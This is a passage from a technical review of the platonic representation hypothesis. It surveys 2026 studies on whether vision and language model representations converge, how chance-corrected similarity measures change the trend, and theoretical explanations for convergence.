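Planning ability was not closely related to similarity either. The ResNet-based model had the least similar representation but succeeded in 76% of maze trials, compared with 72% to 74% for the three larger DINOv2 models. Stitching also gave mixed results. Joining the first half of the DINOv2 predictor to the second half of the SigLIP predictor gave a success rate of 90% in the maze and 62% in a harder task with a wall. Replacing the first half with MAE's lowered the rates to 72% and 0%. All the predictors shared an architecture, an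 objective and the same simulated experience, so some convergence is unsurprising.

### What a survey cannot separate

More capable models tend to be larger, newer and trained on more data, much of it from the same parts of the internet. A rise in similarity with capability could therefore reflect growing overlap in training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility experimentally in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. Models were more similar when their training datasets overlapped and when their tasks overlapped, and most similar when both did. The platonic hypothesis would predict the effect of shared tasks, but shared data could make models more similar even if they had learned nothing about the world beyond their datasets.

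Comparing vision models with language models reduces this problem but does not remove it. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so images and text may emphasize and omit the same things. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable for today's largest models, and that separating the effect of shared data from that of a shared world remains an open problem.

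Architecture is another common cause. Most models in these surveys are transformers, built by researchers who borrow one another's training recipes. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Neighbour overlap may be less sensitive to architecture, but the ResNet's failure to converge in the world-model study suggests that architecture matters for that measure too.

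Surveys can adjust for model family and size, as the astronomy studies did, but not for training data that developers have not disclosed.

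## What remains after correcting for chance, sample size and choice of measure

A similarity score can rise with model size even if the models have no more in common. In 2026, four groups tested how much of the trend that Huh and colleagues reported between language and vision models remains after closer checks. They mostly reused the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, and many of the same models. They agree on much of the evidence but disagree about what it means for convergence.

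### Why larger models score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that both width and depth can inflate similarity scores. Width matters because CKA compares two tables of similarities, and each table includes every input's similarity to itself. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so in a very wide layer of random activations, each input resembles itself and hardly anything else. Two such tables look alike even if the activations are unrelated.

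Suppose two layers produce pure noise for N inputs, with D independent units in each layer. The expected CKA is roughly

D / (N + D).

For 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.2 for layers with 256 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. When there are far more inputs than units, it is close to the number of units divided by the number of inputs (D/N), so using more inputs reduces it. In the comparison of language and vision models, the widest layers had eight units for every input. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance levels are lower than these values, but they still differ between models.

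For k neighbours among N inputs, the neighbour overlap expected by chance is k / (N − 1) regardless of width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Width also inflates the measured similarity of layers that do share signal. Gröger and colleagues show that if two layers share only part of their signal and the number of inputs is fixed, the CKA between them approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however small the shared part is.

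Depth matters because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer vision model with a 32-layer language model gives 384 scores, while comparing it with an 80-layer language model gives 960. The highest random score tends to rise with the number of scores. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws and 3.2 for 1,000. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effect is smaller in real models, but it still favours deeper ones.

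### Correcting the scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with null calibration. They shuffle one model's inputs so that each image is paired with a random caption, and compute the score again. After hundreds of shuffles, they take a threshold τ that about 5% of the scores exceed by chance, and rescale the real score s:

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

The correction changes any score below the threshold to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. The correction for depth recomputes the highest score over all pairs of layers after each shuffle, which raises the threshold for deeper models.

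Shuffling corrects only for chance, so it doesn't remove similarity that comes from the inputs. This similarity is less of a problem when one model receives images and the other receives text.

The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs, each consisting of a language model and a vision model, then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
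|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA is a version that leaves out each input's similarity to itself. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance under both CKA and neighbour overlap. The correction mainly weakened the correlation between CKA and capability, which remained moderate at 0.45. However, Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase in corrected CKA as models grew. They found the same contrast between the two scores when comparing language models with video models, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the two largest video models.

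Another test measured whether the models agree on how far away the nearest inputs are. It used RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel, which counts only inputs that are extremely close together. The raw scores were near 1, but for most pairs of models they were no higher than the scores from shuffled captions. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because with such a narrow kernel hardly any input resembles anything but itself, which leaves little to compare.

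Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities "are converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations in the *Categories*. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. They say it is still unknown why models would converge on neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

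### Searching among millions of images

In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two models can then agree on a neighbour because the set contains no closer match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searching for their neighbours in much larger collections. It compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

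| Neighbours counted | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Both models found closer neighbours in the larger collections, but the two models' neighbours usually differed. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. Both matches are reasonable, but they do not count as an overlap.

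The larger number of candidates does not seem to fully explain the fall in vision–language agreement, because agreement between two models of the same modality fell much less in a collection of a million pairs. The share of queries with the same nearest neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Agreement between two vision models from different families also fell less than agreement between the vision and language models.

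Koepke and colleagues tested several other explanations for the fall in overlap. They replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words, reselected the best layers at each collection size, and used other vision and language models. The longer captions raised the overlap, but in every case it still fell as the collection grew. The overlap between a language model and video or audio models fell in the same way.

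Overlap was stable when the number of neighbours, k, was always 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024, but 1% of a million is 10,000. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the neighbourhoods Gröger and colleagues call local are coarse, and that the shared structure is mostly in broad categories. In the collection of a million, stronger language models no longer had more overlap with DINOv2 when k was 10, but they did when k was 1% of the collection.

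A different experiment shows that a fall in neighbour overlap does not always mean that models disagree more. Koepke and colleagues started with images that had one caption each, then added as many as 11 more images per caption. The vision model's nearest neighbours were now often images with the same caption, while the language model's neighbours had to be other captions. Overlap with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but the measures of overall geometry changed little, with CKA staying between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59.

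### Newer language models and longer captions

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that the trend will continue as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many released after the original survey. They fitted a line relating the original models' benchmark performance to their overlap with DINOv2, then checked how well it predicted the overlap of newer models.

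R² measures how well the line predicted the newer models' overlap. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the newer models' average, and negative for worse ones. On four benchmarks of science questions, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. The newer models had less overlap than the line predicted, and their overlap seemed to level off. Leaving out models with extra training for instructions or reasoning did not change this. The trend partly continued on a test of common sense (R² = 0.30) and on predicting Wikipedia text (0.49), which are closer to what language models are trained to do.

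However, this test used the original Wikipedia captions. Herbst and colleagues found a much stronger link between overlap and general knowledge when they used detailed captions, so short captions may explain some of the levelling off. The test also included only four sizes of one vision model, DINOv2, and overlap might have kept rising with a better one.

Longer captions did not remove the difference between vision and language models. On ImageNet photographs with machine-written captions, their similarity stopped rising when captions reached 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues compared this plateau with the similarity between two vision models, which they treat as a realistic ceiling. The plateau was 83% to 92% of that ceiling when measured with CKA, but only 51% to 58% with RSA.

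The two scores differ because CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which activations vary most. When the researchers kept only the top three directions in each model, the RSA between a vision model and a language model was 0.75. Adding all the other directions reduced it to 0.55, while CKA fell by only 0.01. Adding them hardly changed the RSA between two vision models or between two language models, so they were not just noise. Models of the same modality seem to share a fine structure that models of the other modality lack.

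Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well, because when they compared only images of the same class, which differ in fine details, RSA reached 77% to 85% of the ceiling, higher than for the whole set of images. The models must therefore differ partly in how they relate images of different classes to each other.

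### The same links at different distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how similar they are, whereas neighbour overlap covers only close inputs and ignores their exact distances. Either difference could explain the contrast that Gröger and colleagues found. To separate the two differences, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) needed a score that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores exact distances (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*).

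The analysis used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length of links. An algorithm can build this tree by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to furthest and linking each pair that is not already connected, directly or through other inputs. If a dog is 1.41 from a wolf, the wolf is 3.16 from a lorry, and the dog is 4.47 from the lorry, the tree links the dog to the wolf and the wolf to the lorry.

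A tree for N inputs has N − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. Two unrelated models would share about 2/N of their links, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. After null calibration, all 204 pairs of language and vision models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. The rank correlation between tree overlap and neighbour overlap was 0.968. The researchers conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the global structure of the representations.

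They then tested whether the two models also agree on the lengths of the links they share. Each shared link now counts for

w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for each model's overall scale. Here τ is a tolerance rather than the threshold used in null calibration. A smaller τ demands closer agreement.

| τ | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
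|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores must fall as τ shrinks, so the fall alone is not evidence against convergence. The percentages are consistent with lengths that typically differ by roughly 10% to 20%, and whether that is much depends on how widely distances vary within each model. The trend with model size is better evidence against convergence, because it flattened as lengths were required to match more closely, for both neighbours and trees. It also flattened under another distance measure and with video and text models.

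Neighbour and tree scores fell at nearly the same rate. You et al. therefore argue that the distinction between which inputs are linked and how far apart they are matters more than the distinction between local and global structure. They acknowledge that a spanning tree captures only one kind of global structure.

### When the correction itself removes a trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that the studies reach different conclusions partly because they use tests of different strength. In their lattice of tests, spanning trees and neighbour lists are on separate branches because neither determines the other, but the order of all the distances determines both. Two models can therefore pass a neighbour or tree test and still fail under CKA, which requires more than the same order of distances.

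This does not explain why CKA lost its trend only after null calibration. Shi and colleagues trace that to the calibration. They show that when the inputs are shuffled, the expected CKA between two layers is exactly

√(P_A · P_B) / (N − 1),

where P_A and P_B are the layers' effective dimensions. A layer's effective dimension is 1 if its activations vary along a single direction, and higher if the variation is spread over many. With 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 25 and 100, the chance level is about 0.05. If the second layer's effective dimension is 400, the chance level doubles to 0.10.

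When researchers keep the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if the highest real score comes from other layers. The correction can therefore greatly reduce a large model's score if a few of its layers have high effective dimension. For example, if a small model's highest CKA is 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large model's is 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65, the large model has the higher raw score but the lower corrected score (0.14 compared with 0.20).

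Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Trend before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened sharply or reversed in the three families where the chance threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. It survived in Pythia, where the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold. The researchers had wrongly predicted a clear drop for Pythia as well, but they predicted the thresholds well from each model's activations alone. Combined with the raw scores, the predicted thresholds gave an order for 352 of 357 pairs of corrected Pythia scores, and all 352 were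 correct.

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign in all four families. They therefore consider it an open question whether global similarity grows with model size. But taking the maximum over layers may not be the whole problem. For LLaMA-1, they also corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum. They expected this to preserve the trend, but it reversed again.

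They also tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. Their results for unbiased CKA differ from those of Gröger and colleagues. Unbiased CKA has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly affect it, and in the four families calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. They measured the trend across all models by capability rather than within families by size, but this doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

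### Shorter distances and nearest neighbours in disguise

Shi and colleagues also reconsider why neighbour overlap falls in larger collections. An image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among millions of images than among a thousand, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. They measured overlap with k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. Each doubling of the set would halve the overlap between unrelated models. The measured overlap fell by about a third for vision–language pairs, by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for language models that differed only in their random seed.

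When neighbours made up the same share of the set, overlap with k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4%. This agrees with Koepke and colleagues, who found that overlap was stable when neighbours made up 1% of the set. Studies that use different numbers of inputs can therefore be compared if they count the same share of inputs as neighbours. The fall in overlap is still meaningful despite the change of scale, because vision and language models agree less over short distances than two vision models do.

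Overlap between minimum spanning trees is largely another measure of neighbour overlap, so it reflects global structure less than it seems to. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would make the tree shorter. Shi and colleagues found that, across 136 pairs of language and vision models, about 88% of the shared tree links were nearest-neighbour links. This helps explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap correlate so closely.

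But nearest-neighbour links also make up 84% to 85% of each tree, so most shared links would be of this kind anyway. By these figures, the remaining links, which connect groups of neighbours, are only about a quarter less likely to be shared than nearest-neighbour links. They matched more often than chance in at least 93% of the model pairs. Vision and language models therefore share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this shared structure increases with model size.

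### What the four studies accept and what they dispute

All four studies find that vision and language models are more similar than expected by chance. They also accept that, in the original set-up, neighbour overlap rises with the size or capability of the language model, and that this trend remains after null calibration. None finds that distances match closely across the models.

Gröger and colleagues suggest that models may use different distance scales while preserving the order of distances. Evidence from pretrained models is against this. Shi and colleagues fitted a curve that could stretch one model's distances in any way that kept their order, but it explained only about 0.1% more of the difference between vision and language models than a straight line did. The order of distances must therefore often differ between the models, as the low RSA scores on ImageNet also suggest.

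The main dispute is over whether similarity beyond near neighbours grows with model capability. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that it does, You and colleagues think their spanning trees show that it does, and Shi and colleagues consider neither case proven. Researchers also disagree about how much the shared neighbours matter. Gröger and colleagues see them as the core of what converges, while Koepke and colleagues see them as a sign of broad categories that any two models trained on internet data would share.

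Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling every activation vector to the same length. Shi and colleagues found that the correlation between overlap and model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. A few extreme activations were therefore enough to reverse the trend, though this result covers only one family of models at one depth.

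## Theoretical reasons for convergence and for its failure

Researchers dispute how strongly similarity grows with capability, but the representations of vision and language models are clearly more alike than chance would predict. Explaining why would help predict which other networks will converge. The similarity should extend to networks with unfamiliar designs if it comes from the tasks or the data, but it may not if it comes from one way of training.

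### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why better models should become more alike. One is the multitask hypothesis, which says that few representations can serve many tasks. A network that only has to tell dogs from lorries could rely on fur, legs or wheels. If it also has to name breeds and judge distances, most of these shortcuts fail. Each task and each training example rules out some representations, so fewer remain as a model learns to do more. Cao and Yamins (2024) call the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions the contravariance principle.

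According to the capacity hypothesis, large networks trained on the same objective should have more similar representations than small ones, even if their architectures differ, because they are more likely to be able to express the optimal representation. Small networks may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations. The argument assumes that one representation is optimal for the objective, and it requires enough data and a training method that can find that optimum. Networks with different objectives would converge only if those objectives have similar optima.

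Large networks can also fit the same data in many complicated ways. According to the simplicity hypothesis, deep networks are biased towards simple fits, and larger networks more strongly so. Part of this bias comes from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which keeps weights small. Huh and colleagues argue that the bias exists even without such penalties.

The three pressures depend on the training procedure to different degrees. A task rules out the same representations regardless of which method found the weights. Capacity helps only if training can find the optimum. The preference for simplicity probably depends most on the procedure, because a different optimiser or penalty could favour a different solution.

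The multitask argument also does not guarantee similar representations, because tasks constrain only a network's outputs. If an invertible linear map is applied to a layer's activations, the next layer's weights can undo it, however many tasks use that layer. Such a map can change which inputs have nearby activations, so two networks could solve every task perfectly and still have low neighbour overlap.

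### From co-occurrence to inner products

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for contrastive learning methods such as SimCLR, which train a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. In their idealised world, discrete events happen one after another, and each modality records them in its own way. Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing observations a and b as a pair from the same stretch of time, and P(a) the overall probability of a.

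In a random pair, a and b appear together with probability P(a)P(b). The best guess about whether a pair is real therefore depends on the ratio of P(a, b) to P(a)P(b). The network has to express its guess as the inner product (dot product) of two vectors, f(a) and f(b), so the optimum is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. The offset c must be a constant, not a function of a, because everything else in the equation is symmetric in a and b. Not every table of PMI values can be written as inner products, but Huh and colleagues show that this is possible if the world is smooth enough.

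Suppose that 100 pairs of photographs taken close together contain the following:

| | Dog | Cat | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| **Cat** | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| **Lorry** | 3 | 3 | 34 |

Dogs and cats each make up 30% of the photographs, so by chance a dog would be followed by a cat in 9% of pairs. The actual figure is 12%, so their PMI is log(0.12 / 0.09) ≈ 0.29. For a dog and a lorry it is log(0.03 / 0.12) ≈ −1.39. Each animal's PMI with itself is 0.51, and the lorry's is 0.75.

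These values determine the distances between the vectors. The squared distance between f(a) and f(b) is ⟨f(a), f(a)⟩ + ⟨f(b), f(b)⟩ − 2⟨f(a), f(b)⟩, and the offset cancels. The vector for the dog is therefore about 0.67 from the vector for the cat and 2.01 from the vector for the lorry.

Now suppose a text model receives a one-word caption for each photograph ("dog", "cat" or "lorry"). The captions occur together exactly as often as the photographs, so the PMI values are the same, and a contrastive text model should learn the same distances. This step requires a one-to-one match between events and observations in each modality, so that changing from photographs to words only renames the rows and columns of the table.

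If the captions say "pet" for both dogs and cats, the match is no longer one-to-one. The text model has to put both animals at the same point, so the distance between them falls from 0.67 to 0. The distance from "pet" to "lorry" is 1.98, almost the same as before. Captions that leave out details can remove fine structure while preserving coarse structure, which resembles what Koepke and colleagues found in real vision and language models.

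Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. For other cases, they suggest a weaker version, in which the information shared by the two inputs limits how similar their representations can become. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, set up a more general framework in which the map from reality to each modality can be one-to-one, lossy or random. They note that no theory yet guarantees convergence under realistic assumptions.

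The argument seems to work for colours. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in CIFAR-10 images. The arrangement roughly matched the one in language models, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

### Shared content under different words

Another theory does not require one-to-one observation. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that two languages share abstract content but express it differently. They test this with artificial languages whose sentences are generated as trees. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these expands in turn, and the symbols at the bottom are the words. The two languages use the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols at the lower levels, so a sentence and its translation share only the upper levels of the tree.

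The best way to predict the next word in such a language is to work up from the words to the abstract symbols, then back down to the next word. If successive layers of a network carry out these steps, its representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar in the middle layers. They should never be identical, because the middle layers also have to retain details about the words for later steps.

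Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers, both within a single model trained on both languages and between two models trained on one language each. Similarity was higher when the languages shared more levels of the tree. OLMo-3-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, showed a similar pattern for English and Polish.

The theory also made the new prediction that subtracting the part of a layer that a linear map can predict from the previous layer should make the representations of translations more similar, because the remainder should be mostly newly computed information. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in pretrained language models. Their theory explains partial similarity better than the PMI argument, but it assumes that the data share an abstract structure.

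### Equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

Other theorists ask when a network's outputs determine its representation. Classifiers and language models usually compute the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is the final representation of the input, g(y) is a vector for each possible output, and the sum runs over all outputs y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that if two models of this kind always give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map connects their representations.

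To see why, compare each output with a reference output y₀:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If f(x) has M dimensions and M of the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, these equations determine f(x). Two models that assign the same probabilities have the same left-hand sides, so each representation is a linear function of the other. Having M independent vectors requires more possible outputs than dimensions. GPT-2, an early language model, easily meets this requirement with its roughly 50,000 tokens, but a classifier with ten labels and a 512-dimensional final layer does not.

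In experiments by Roeder and colleagues, networks' representations came closer to being linear maps of each other as capacity and training data increased, which fits the capacity hypothesis. However, agreement up to a linear map does not guarantee high neighbour overlap or CKA. The theorem also covers only the final representation and requires both models to predict the same outputs, so it does not explain similarity between vision and language models.

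Separately trained networks rarely give exactly the same probabilities, and nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove the second point in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by rearranging a classifier's classes. In the first classifier, the classes form clusters around a circle, and each cluster points towards the output vector for its own label. A second classifier has the same clusters in a different order. If the output vectors are long, both classifiers give the right label a probability close to 1 and every other label a probability close to 0. Their outputs are almost identical, but no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

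In a simulated example, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average CCA correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

They found a similar rearrangement in two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional final representation. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. The networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55. Their outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the example shows only that networks with similar performance can have different representations. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions is also unusual, and a wider layer might leave less room for this kind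 of rearrangement.

Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter measure of the difference between outputs, which also compares the log-probabilities of very unlikely answers. They proved that if two models' outputs are close enough by this measure, their representations must be similar. The outputs of the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. In tests on artificial data, which used networks with layers of 16 to 256 units, the wider networks had more similar outputs by this measure and more similar representations.

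These results refine the contravariance principle. A task with one obvious answer per input may constrain the representation very little, however accurate the network is. A task constrains it more if the network also has to get the relative probabilities of the other answers right.

### How noisy training can select one solution

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove full convergence for a very simple kind of network. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. Ziyin and Chuang place it between two fixed matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger network:

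f(x) = M_out W_D ⋯ W₁ M_in x.

Two such networks can have different depths, widths and fixed matrices. Each also receives its own invertible linear transformation of the inputs, as a rough stand-in for a different modality. According to the theorem, every layer of one network ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale.

This is surprising because most of the best solutions do not match. Multiplying one layer's weights by an invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse changes the representation but not the output. However, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of examples, does not treat these solutions equally. To a first approximation, it minimises

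average loss + η · E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where η is the step size and the second term is the average squared size of the gradient for a single example.

Larger activations in a layer increase the gradients of the weights after it and decrease those of the weights before it, so the penalty is lowest at one balance between the two. Ziyin and Chuang show that this balance depends on the function being learned, the spread of the original inputs and the noise in the labels, but not on the fixed matrices or how each network's inputs were transformed. Both networks therefore reach the same representation.

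The proof requires layers that are wide enough, label noise that is independent of the input, and training that reaches the global minimum with very small steps. Ziyin and Chuang describe several ways in which convergence can fail:

- Weight decay makes the representation depend on how the inputs were transformed, a result also proved in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the main theorem first appeared.
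- Gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no random batches, preserves the effects of the starting weights.
- Transforming the labels differently for each network changes what they learn.
- Training can stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum.
- One network's inputs can contain information that the other's lack.
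- The shared solution can be so sensitive to small weight changes that SGD cannot settle there.

They conclude that none of the three pressures causes convergence in this model. The networks learn a single task, and the competing solutions all compute the same function, so these solutions do not differ in capacity or simplicity. This shows that convergence can occur without the three pressures, though they may still be present in real networks.

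The model also differs from real networks in that its middle layers do little useful computation, which is why they all match, whereas the layers of real networks differ from one another. The sensitivity to labels is a problem too, because vision and language models usually learn to predict different things. Ziyin and Chuang leave open whether training methods other than SGD would have the same effect, so the explanation may not cover networks trained in other ways.

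### What the procedure and the objective decide

Shi and colleagues prove two theorems about models that train independently. The first is about a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W:

x̂ = W E x.

Here too, multiplying E by an invertible matrix and W by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Under gradient flow, EEᵀ − WᵀW stays constant during training, so an initial imbalance between the two matrices never disappears, however much data the model receives. Two runs with independent random starts will almost certainly have a CKA below 1. Weight decay or forcing W to be the transpose of E removes the imbalance, and the distances then agree across runs given enough data.

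Experiments with linear autoencoders supported the theorem. Without weight decay or another constraint, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size met the researchers' thresholds for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably on all three measures when trained with 4,096 or more examples.

Weight decay therefore helps convergence in this theorem but prevents it in Ziyin and Chuang's. The results are compatible because weight decay makes the solution depend on the data instead of the starting weights. Two runs on the same kind of data then agree, but two networks that receive differently transformed data do not.

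The starting weights may matter less in ordinary networks. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on up to 250,000 images and compared their representations just before the output. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and neighbours at the largest sample size. Without it, all 96 still agreed on neighbours, although the researchers had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable.

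The second theorem compares two contrastive objectives. One is InfoNCE, the kind of objective in Huh and colleagues' argument, and the other is the spectral contrastive loss. In an idealised model with a finite set of inputs and enough data, if InfoNCE puts two inputs at a squared distance D, the spectral loss puts them at

2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same but the proportions are not. The two models therefore agree on every neighbour list and spanning tree, while their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive. This is the pattern that Gröger and colleagues suggested for real models.

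Even in the idealised model, agreement on the order of distances can take an enormous amount of data. With about 270 million examples, no pair of models agreed on the order of all distances among eight inputs, but with about 17 billion, 94 of 96 pairs did. In real networks trained on 500,000 images, none of the 64 pairs with different objectives agreed even on neighbours. A curve that preserved the order of distances explained only about 15% of the difference that remained after a straight-line fit. The theorem shows that a change of objective can produce the Aristotelian pattern, but the pattern did not appear in these networks.

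### Alignment as shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trace convergence to the attributes of the inputs. They model a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute that the input has:

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z is a list of ones and zeros that shows which attributes input X has. M is a list of weights, one for each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies Z and M entry by entry. A contains the direction for each attribute, and η is noise. Z is the same for every model, but M, A and η can differ.

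Suppose each photograph has four attributes with equal weights, the directions are perpendicular, and there is no noise. If each representation has length 1, two photographs that share three attributes have an inner product of 0.75, and two that share only one have 0.25. Another model might weight the attributes differently and get other values, but the photographs that share three attributes are still closer as long as the weights do not differ too much. Two models can therefore agree on which photographs are neighbours even if the exact distances differ.

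Bangachev and colleagues tested parts of this account. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features were often more similar across modalities than the original activations. They also compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found more similarity for more frequent words. This fits the idea that noise comes from limited data and would help explain why models trained on more data are more alike.

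The account also gives a reason for real similarity to increase with width, whereas Gröger and colleagues had attributed the increase to chance. A wider layer has more room for nearly perpendicular directions, so unrelated attributes interfere with each other less. Across 30 models, the directions in the learned dictionaries were closer to perpendicular in wider models, but the original activations showed no such trend.

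The model's main weakness is that it assumes a single list of attributes that applies to every network. It explains why networks that pick out the same attributes would have similar neighbours, but not why they would pick out the same attributes.

### What are the networks converging on?

Even if networks converge, they may not converge on reality. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models does not establish what their internal states represent. They draw on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view in poor light. We cannot tell from correlation alone whether the state represents "dog", with occasional errors, or "dog or horse in poor light". If two models have matching states, the same question arises for both.

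A common view in philosophy is that a state's content depends on its function in the wider system. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how later parts of a network use a state and how the state contributes to success or failure at a task. They also treat the work of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of the disjunction problem. This seems to be a stretch, because that work does not address what the models' states mean.

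*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) accepts that models trained on text, images, audio and brain recordings share a structure, but rejects the conclusion that this structure reflects a fundamental level of reality. It suggests that the structure could also come from the algorithms that produce the representations, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth.

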